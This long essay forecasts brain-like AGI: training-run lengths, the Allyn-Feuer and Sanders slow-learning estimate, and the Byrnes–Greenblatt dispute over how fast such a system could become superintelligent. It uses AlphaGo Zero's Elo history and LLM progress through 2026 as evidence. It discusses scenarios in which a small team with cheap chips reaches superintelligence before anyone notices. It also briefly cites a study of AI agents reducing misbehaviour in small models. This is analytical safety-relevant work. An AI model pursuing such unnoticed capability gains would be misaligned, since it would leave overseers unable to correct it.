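If a training run lasts too long, a rival that starts later on better hardware will overtake it. At the rate of hardware improvement Sevilla and colleagues assumed, the longest sensible run was 3.6 years. Better algorithms also favor starting later, and counting them lowered the limit to 1.2 years. Allowing for growing budgets as well lowered it to six and a half months, or about ten months if a company could add new chips during the run.

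Epoch AI later put progress in algorithms at 3 times a year and in hardware at 1.35 times. Growth at those rates gives

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

with a range from 6 to 14 months once it allowed for uncertainty in the rates.

The same reasoning applies to a brain-like system that needs a fixed amount of computing. In one row of the earlier table, ten H100s take eight years to train it. At Epoch AI's rates, a researcher on that budget would do best to wait about 21 months and then train for under nine months, finishing in less than two and a half years. A researcher with more money would buy more chips. Nobody with a choice would start the eight-year run, so it is a poor forecast even if Carlsmith's central estimate is right.

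This calculation assumes the same rate of progress as LLMs, which may be a mistake. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by Byrnes, cites three estimates of that rate, all of them about a factor of 3 or 4 per year. Byrnes argues that these gains, to the extent they are real, come largely from LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. If only hardware improved, the researcher with ten chips would do best to wait nearly three years, and would finish after a little over six. But brain-like algorithms might improve much faster than LLMs at first, since engineers would only just have started looking for ways to make them more efficient.

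Byrnes makes a similar argument about engineering when he asks why anyone would run a year-long training if a few months' work could make it much faster. Suppose a run would take *N* months, and *m* months of engineering would make it *f* times faster. The work pays for itself if

*m* + *N* ÷ *f* < *N*

If a training run would take twelve months, spending three months making it faster first saves time overall as long as the speed increases by more than a third. Doubling the speed would cut the total to nine months, including the three months of work. Improvements of that size are common in young software, so he is probably right that year-long runs won't last.

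The argument weakens as runs get shorter. If training takes two months, spending three months on engineering to speed it up can't save time overall on a single run, however large the speedup. Developers would still do the work if they expected to train many times, or if it also made the finished system cheaper to use. But the argument explains how years would turn into months much better than how months would turn into weeks.

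The timeline also depends on how long the engineering takes. In 2021 Byrnes noted that seven years passed between AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, and GPT-2, while companies built special chips and software and trained people to use them. He guessed that a new kind of algorithm would need three to six years to get from a student's rough code to large-scale use, because much of the money, equipment and expertise would carry over. One commenter was more optimistic, having taken less than a year with two colleagues to turn a rough mathematical paper into fast software that solved a real problem. That project fits Byrnes's later estimate of a "few months" better than his earlier one, but the software ran on an old laptop and was a long way from AGI.

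Better chips and better engineering don't shorten the part of training that happens in real time. If a system has to see two winters before it can judge a repair, waiting for next year's chips only delays the first one it sees. Developers in that position should start early on whatever hardware they have. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the opposite when computing is the limit.

### Failed runs

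All the times so far are for a run in which nothing goes wrong. Sevilla and colleagues note that hardware breaks during large runs and that bugs can force developers to discard half-finished ones. Engineers training Meta's language model OPT reported that they couldn't keep 128 linked machines running for more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to find and fix. A run on ten chips would have far fewer breakdowns, and after each one the developers could resume from the last saved copy.

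A design mistake would add more time if it meant repeating a full-length run. In 2021 Byrnes expected that getting to transformative AI might take only one or two such runs, along with many smaller studies. He cited GPT-3 as a precedent. As far as he knew, OpenAI trained it at full size once, with settings it had worked out on smaller models, and the result was good enough. He also expected developers to be able to salvage a run that went partly wrong.

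GPT-3 is an encouraging example but an easier case, because researchers had already found that an LLM's errors fall smoothly as it grows, which let them predict a large model's errors from those of small ones. Nobody knows whether a brain-like system would be as predictable. Researchers might see a small version learn to see and handle objects and still be unable to tell whether the full version will learn to plan a project. If the designers set up an early stage of development wrongly, they might have to restart from a copy saved near the beginning.

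If each run takes five months and the third is the first to succeed, the developers need fifteen months. If each run needed only a few chips, they could save much of that time by doing many runs at once. A company with DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could train 200 differently designed systems on ten chips each and pick the best. That works well for everything the systems learn from books and simulations. But 200 systems would need 200 sets of teachers and robots for the real-time lessons, so the company would probably drop most of them before that stage.

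Byrnes was much more cautious in 2021 than he later became. He called it "plausible", meaning a probability above 25%, that training would add less than five years to the time until transformative AI arrives, allowing for several runs. His later estimates of months and weeks are for one successful run, which explains part of the difference.

### A forecast of slow learning

The best-known forecast on the other side is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, had done well in several forecasting competitions. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people. They calculated this by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. They gave one of these steps,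 finding a way for AGIs to learn faster than people, a 40% chance.

They argued that people learn almost everything important by acting, seeing what happens and trying again, and that it takes 20 to 30 years of this to produce a skilled worker. Their example was a chef who bakes a hundred soufflés, improving the recipe after each one. An AI chef would also have to wait for each soufflé to bake. They also imagined a child who grew up strapped to a chair with nothing but films, sounds and tastes, and doubted that any selection of them would enable the child to get up and go to college. They wrote that if machines had to learn as people do, algorithms and hardware ready by 2043 would not produce working AI chemists and lawyers until around 2073.

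The 40% covers only the years to 2043, so it isn't the probability that brain-like AGI could ever learn quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected suitable hardware to arrive shortly before then, which would leave little time to invent faster training. They listed possible ways to speed up training, including realistic simulations, large collections of recordings of people at work, and many agents updating one shared model. They thought at least one of these would have to succeed spectacularly.

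They also estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. If AGI needed that much, 2,048 H100s would take thousands of years to get through thirty years of learning, and how quickly people learn to make soufflés would hardly matter. They were very unsure of this, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times as much computing as the brain.

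Baking soufflés is a good example of a skill that has to be learned in sequence, but it doesn't support the figure of 20 to 30 years. At an hour each, a hundred soufflés take about four days of continuous baking, or 0.06% of twenty years. An adult has many such skills, but a machine could practise several at once while the soufflés were in the oven. Training would take decades only if nearly every hour of an upbringing were as hard to speed up as baking, including the hours spent reading, listening to teachers and sleeping.

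One critic argued that if an AI ran at ten times human speed, and researchers could speed up most of what it needed for computer research by the same factor, it could get through twenty years of learning in two, even if copies didn't share what they learned. It could then help to automate the rest. For physical skills, the critic thought that running 10,000 copies would cut the time at least tenfold. Based on existing methods, a system might need about 10,000 rounds of trying and updating, with many copies acting in each round. If each round lasted an hour, that would take a little over a year.

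One of the two forecasters agreed with most of this. The forecaster replied that if AGI algorithms already existed in 2023, training time would not prevent reaching the goal by 2043, but it would become an obstacle if the algorithms arrived in 2038. The remaining disagreement was about learning in the real world, where mistakes have serious consequences and a person often has to judge whether an attempt has succeeded. The forecaster found it hard to imagine a system becoming the world's best swimming instructor through huge numbers of parallel trials on children. It might instead become an excellent AI researcher first, then apply what it had learned to teaching swimming, without any child drowning. The forecaster saw no insurmountable barrier and was open to raising the 40%, but added that the other forecaster was more pessimistic.

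## How fast would such a system improve once it matched adults?

A brain-like AGI trained at 100 times human speed could do a year's worth of human thinking in less than four days as soon as it reached adult level. Its owners could also run as many copies as they had chips for, which would give them a very large and fast workforce of ordinary ability. How soon the system would also think much *better* than people depends on how much more research and computing that takes, which we can't infer from a short training run.

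### Byrnes's case for a short step

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that the step to superintelligence would take at most two calendar years and 30 person-years of research, which a team of fifteen could do. He starts counting when the new kind of AI first does something that makes many people see it as a path to AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. He doesn't expect a superintelligence to know everything already. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, then spend a day reading and understand it more deeply than any expert does.

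His main reason is that he thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is fairly simple. Every obstacle he can imagine between a brain-like system and superintelligence would also stop the system from using language or doing intellectual work that LLMs can't do, so by the time it could do those things, its developers would have overcome nearly all the obstacles.

Byrnes thinks LLMs developed more gradually because they imitate people. An LLM trained on enough human text can reproduce much of what people know, which makes it useful early but gives it no clear way to surpass them. A brain-like learner has to work things out for itself. His example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created although they had grown up without a grammatical language. He expects that an LLM trained on text without grammar would never start writing grammatical sentences. He argues that a learner that can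 reach human understanding on its own can keep improving with more training and a trivial amount of further research.

Developers could also improve such a system by giving it more neurons, running it faster, making it more curious and less interested in status, and letting its copies pool what they learned. One objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that developers would use these advantages before the system reached human level, to make up for its weaknesses, and so would have fewer easy gains left afterwards. Byrnes answers that progress can only be slow if something is slow to fix. He challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would let the system do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence throughout hundreds of person-years of experiments.

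### What the Go programs did

Byrnes's favourite comparison is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Byrnes says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more.

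Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, is a good test of this claim because several sources give its strength at different times. They measure it in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should win with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives about a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 1,600 points leaves the weaker player about one win in 10,000 games.

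| Training time | AlphaGo Zero's level |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Human amateur, trying to take as many stones as possible |
| 15 hours | About 2,400 points, near the thousandth-best human |
| 20 hours | Uses tactics typical of professionals |
| 36 hours | Passes the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol (3,739 points) |
| 40 hours | About 4,000 points, somewhat above the best human |
| 40 days, with a larger network | 5,185 points |

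The descriptions at 3 and 20 hours come from Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*, and the 36-hour figure comes from Discover. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the ratings of 3,739 and 5,185. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research and wrote a long reply to Byrnes, read the ratings at 15 and 40 hours off a graph in DeepMind's paper. His readings fit the other figures, since a program that passed 3,739 points at 36 hours could well have reached 4,000 four hours later.

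The program therefore went from amateur to better than any human with about twelve times as much training. Most of that gain came between 15 and 40 hours, when it gained 1,600 points while its total training time less than tripled. Progress then slowed, and the next 1,185 points took a 24-fold increase in total training time, even with a larger network. Per tenfold increase in training time, the program gained less than a quarter as many points above the human range as it had in the upper part of that range.

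These figures support Byrnes's view that little research was needed, because the program passed through the human range and went far beyond it using the same method. They give less support to his view on computing, because the strongly superhuman 40-day system needed well over twenty times as much computing as one that was slightly better than the best human.

Go also made improvement unusually easy. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* notes that Go is a tightly constrained game in which nothing is hidden, and that training required an accurate simulation of millions of games. The program always had an opponent of its own strength and always found out who had won, advantages that a system trying to become a better manager than any human would lack.

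### Half a century or a day?

AI Impacts, the group that compared brains with supercomputers, also studied how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in various tasks. It found that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, and Go programs took more than 30. In one well-known image recognition test, computers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

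These figures are consistent with AlphaZero's 24 hours. The 49 years include the time spent inventing better chess programs and waiting for faster computers, whereas the 24 hours cover one training run of a finished algorithm. AlphaZero is the better guide to brain-like AGI if one algorithm can take it from mediocre to brilliant, and the chess history is the better guide if each step needs a new idea.

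The answer also depends on where the human range begins. Go programs took decades to cross a range that starts with people who hardly know the game. The range is much narrower among people who have all trained hard for years, and an adult-level system would start with the equivalent of a full education. A forecast for such a system should therefore use only the time chess and Go programs took to get from the level of trained players to the level of the best, which was shorter than the time they took to cross the whole range.

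Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and brain-like AGI to AlphaGo and its successors. DeepMind (2017) rated the older program Crazy Stone at about 1,900 points and the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, at about 3,100. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero was above 5,000. On this comparison, it looks realistic for brain-like AGI to go from its first impressive result to far beyond human ability in two years.

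Greenblatt pointed out that the comparison with AlphaGo also implies things that Byrnes doesn't expect. Good Go programs existed before AlphaGo, so by analogy LLMs should be able to do a large share of human work before the new kind of AI arrives. The new AI should then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of computing power, as AlphaGo did. Byrnes had called the comparison imperfect, and it supports his timing much better than his picture of a few people with a few chips surprising an unprepared world.

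### How much more computing would it take?

Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman at Go took between 30 and 300 times as much computing. He measures ability in standard deviations. In a normal distribution, someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of people, and someone two above is better than 98%. He placed a skilled player at 2 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human. The gap is 5.5, so if each tenfold increase in computing adds *r* standard deviations, the computing has to grow by a factor of

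10^(5.5 ÷ *r*)

He put *r* at 2 to 4 based on AlphaGo Zero's record. Those values give a factor of 24 to 560, a little wider than his own range.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a smaller gain for AI in general, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in "effective" computing, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. It compares two LLMs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams that people also take. GPT-4, which used 10 to 30 times as much effective computing, scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the American law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam.

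He also made an estimate from brains, which is closer to Byrnes's kind of AI. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or about 12%, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher in IQ. A brain ten times larger would be about 20 such steps above average, which implies a gain of

20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations

If the larger brain also needed ten times as much experience, it would take a hundred times as much computing, and the gain per tenfold increase in computing would be 3.

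| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Extra computing from skilled to strongly superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs on exams | 1.2 | 38,000 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, low | 2 | 560 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, high | 4 | 24 times |
| Brain size and IQ | 6 | 8 times |

The last row is the most favourable to Byrnes and the least reliable. No human brain is anywhere near ten times the normal size, and large brains and high IQs may both result partly from fewer harmful mutations. Greenblatt gives this estimate little weight, though he expects AI to move closer to it once AI is well beyond human ability.

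Whether a factor of 300 matters depends on how much computing the first adult-level system needs. If it trains on ten chips, as Byrnes expects, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would supply about 200 times as much computing in the same time, and many companies could afford that many. If the first system already fills one of the world's largest data centres, nobody could quickly multiply the computing by 300, and the developers would have to wait for new chips or find better algorithms. Much of the dispute about progress beyond adults is therefore about how efficient the first adult-level system will be.

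### Weaker versions on larger machines

Greenblatt's main objection is that developers will have a poor version of the new AI before they have a good one. He thinks early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime, and he expects those versions to beat people at some specific tasks already. He expects someone with a far larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. On this view, the bottleneck Byrnes asks for is the slow work of making the algorithm efficient.

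If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, closing a 1,000-fold gap takes

ln 1,000 ÷ ln *g* years

At the yearly factor of 3 that Epoch AI has used for LLMs, closing the gap would take a little over six years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the factor at several-fold, possibly ten or more, with great uncertainty. At ten, the gap would close in three years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher estimate for developers who are catching up with a level of ability that others have already reached. They may improve by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, which would close the gap in 20 to 30 months. Even at the fastest of these rates, closing the gap would take most of Byrnes's two years.

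Byrnes doubts that such rates would apply. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that the core learning algorithm of LLMs has improved in efficiency by less than a factor of ten since the transformer took over in 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies largely on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations they tested brought small gains, totaling less than a factor of ten. It accounts for a 6,930-fold total gain by 2023, and nearly 90% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that help more as models grow. The largest was the switch to the transformer from an older design.

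Byrnes also breaks down a striking example. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold drop. His rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5, and better data 8:

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

Byrnes concludes that researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start on a new method, so a brain-like system would already be efficient when it first produced impressive results. However, slow improvement could also mean that better algorithms exist but are hard to find. If brain-like algorithms started out 1,000 times less efficient than the best possible ones and improved by 30% a year, closing the gap would take about 26 years. He calls the history of LLMs weak evidence either way.

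The history of Go fits Greenblatt's view better on this point. In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the robotics researcher says that by 2020 the open-source program KataGo had cut the computing needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. So DeepMind built a superhuman player well before anyone found the most efficient way to train one. If brain-like AGI followed the same pattern, the first impressive systems would need a lot of computing, and those that needed much less would appear a few years later. But a 40-fold gap is much smaller than a 1,000-fold one, and AlphaGo Zero passed every human within two days despite it.

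Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions of the new algorithm with LLMs, or to train these versions on enormous amounts of human work. That would make them useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and spread their improvement over a longer period. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and a module that made her repeat his words would make it harder for her to learn. Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on public code improves them at many other tasks, and that developers need only find *some* way to use human data. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because companies already own the data and the LLMs and would have good reason to try using them.

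In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI and LLMs would share. Because the human brain is a neural network, he expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. The more AGI and LLMs have in common, the easier it should be to combine them.

Greenblatt expects the step from unimpressive results to superintelligence to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. He gave a 3% chance to the extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips makes that step in under two weeks. He thinks that once AI can do all of AI research, the first year might bring as much progress as five years at the earlier pace. Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development in this way. He thinks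 a system good at research would already have passed the critical stage, so its help would only shorten the last part of a short period.

### Other answers to Byrnes's challenge

Another commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. Because evolution improves animals step by step, and each step has to be useful when it appears, a machine with only some of the innovations should also work, perhaps at the level of an unskilled person or at enormous cost. Finding the rest could take years.

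One reader answered that copying a finished design differs from evolving one. Steam engines developed from simpler ones that also worked, but someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Byrnes added that a partial brain might well work without impressing anybody. He has a point. A rat's brain is extremely useful to a rat, but a machine with a rat's abilities would look feeble beside an LLM. His answer is weaker for the innovations that separate an ordinary person from a brilliant one, because a machine that lacked only those could hold down a job and still be far from superintelligent.

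Byrnes expects neuroscience to fill such gaps quickly. Once researchers understand in outline how the brain figures things out, they can draw on about 100,000 papers on its details whenever they get stuck. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely. These papers have not yet led anyone to the algorithm, though they may be much easier to use once somebody knows what to look for.

Running out of teachers might be a bigger obstacle. The same commenter noted that the ways people learn from others may work less well near the top of the human range, because nobody is left to learn from. Once a system has absorbed all the books, videos and simulations on medicine, it can't learn more by reading at 100 times human speed. It has to discover what no doctor knows, partly through slow experiments. AlphaZero never faced this change because it learned from its own games throughout training.

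Waiting for experimental results limits what the system knows more than how well it thinks. In mathematics, programming and AI research on small models, it could test its ideas quickly and keep improving. In medicine or politics, it might be much better than people at choosing the next experiment but still have to wait for the result, so new cures would take time. It would still meet Byrnes's definition of superintelligence, which requires only the ability to figure things out.

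### Who would notice an immature system?

George hopes people will have time to adapt, but that depends on someone noticing the system while it is still immature. Byrnes expects hardly anyone to look, because LLMs already do so much that a new kind of AI will struggle to attract attention or earn money until it can do something they can't. He compares its position just before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has a few enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but that most people ignore. A system with a five-year-old's grasp of the world would presumably be in this position, since companies would have little use for it when they can already rent a program that writes software.

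Byrnes doesn't expect developers to release the early versions either. If training is cheap, they won't need the income, and instead of spending a month preparing a product, an engineer could spend it making the system much more capable.

Robotics is the most likely exception. A five-year-old can get dressed, tidy up toys and learn a new game from a short explanation, but the robot arm that learned from simulated demonstrations failed at simple tasks more than half the time. A machine with a small child's dexterity and common sense would therefore amaze roboticists, even if it couldn't write an essay. Byrnes accepts that an early version might make money in robotics, but thinks most people could still regard it as a specialised technology.

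John Carmack, the video game programmer who founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, has said he expects the first recognisable AGI to be something like a toddler. Engineers and developmental psychologists could study and teach it. Its developers could save a copy at any stage and examine it for years, while a child would keep growing up. Byrnes accepts that developers could go slowly, but only if they were well ahead of their rivals and kept the algorithm secret. Even then, he expects them to gain months at best.

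Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a later stage in a 2025 interview with Patel. He imagined a system like an exceptionally able 15-year-old who is eager to learn but doesn't yet know how to do most jobs. Companies would put it to work as a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn by trial and error. This is close to what Byrnes means by an AI that can figure out anything it doesn't know. They differ mainly on whether the system would be released to the public at that stage. A company with investors to satisfy would be tempted to release a system that could learn any job, while a small group with cheap chips could keep it in the laboratory.

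Seth Herd, who used to work in a lab that built detailed models of the cortex, hopes that such systems will "learn badly before they learn well". He argues that most people think hard about a danger only when it is immediate and obvious, so watching a machine learn might make them take the danger seriously. He expects that working out the cortical algorithm will take a lot of experimenting. He would prefer AGI to come from LLMs with added memory, which might start below human level and improve slowly.

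Byrnes agrees that brain-like systems will learn badly at first, but he thinks they have already been doing so for decades, in small research models that hardly anyone outside the field knows about. Herd's hope therefore depends on systems that learn badly but do something else well enough to attract attention. A clumsy household robot that improved from week to week would attract far more attention than a program slowly learning to read.

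### What LLMs did in 2025 and 2026

LLMs have begun to cross the human range, so they offer a partial test of how fast AI improves there. The top tier of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, contains research-level problems that take specialists a long time. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

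Epoch AI staff then graded six recent models by hand on tasks they do themselves, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

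Other evidence shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September but not on software engineering. Jang had LLMs run experiments on his Go program. According to the summary of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, they were good at carrying out experiments and adjusting settings but struggled to choose the next question or abandon a dead end.

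A system can be far better than most adults at one task and worse than a competent employee at another. A model can practise mathematics problems with definite answers millions of times and find out whether it was right, but research plans have no definite answers to check against. This difference comes more from the tasks than from the type of AI, so it would affect a brain-like system too. Such a system might surpass people in mathematics within days of finishing its training but take much longer to surpass the best managers.

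The speed of progress on FrontierMath is harder to apply to a brain-like system. AI companies achieved it with vast amounts of computing, data from paid experts and training aimed at problems of this kind. A brain-like system is supposed to need much less of all three, which could make it improve faster. Its abilities might also be more even. A person who can do research-level mathematics can usually tell a good plan from a bad one in the same field, and a machine with a similar algorithm might have both abilities.

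Some of what Byrnes wrote about LLMs in 2025 is now out of date. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that no one had solved despite a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. He is still right that an important idea can stay undiscovered for a very long time even when many people are looking for it. But the hypothesis no longer works as an example of a problem that might remain unsolved despite billions of dollars of AI investment.

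He also underestimated how much LLMs would contribute to research. He expected them to remain a "mundane productivity enhancer", like programming tools and search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

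His larger claim, that LLMs will never reach AGI, is still unsettled. His test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. Models that can't yet meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee are probably some way from passing his test.

LLMs that can do research might help find the cortical algorithm and could then help make it efficient. That would bring brain-like AGI closer and shorten the time it takes to go from matching adults to surpassing them. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and said it would hardly change his concerns. LLMs also make other AI advances harder to notice. In 2020, a program that could converse like a child would have caused a sensation. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI that could do far more, and most of them would have had no reason to pay attention to such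 a program.
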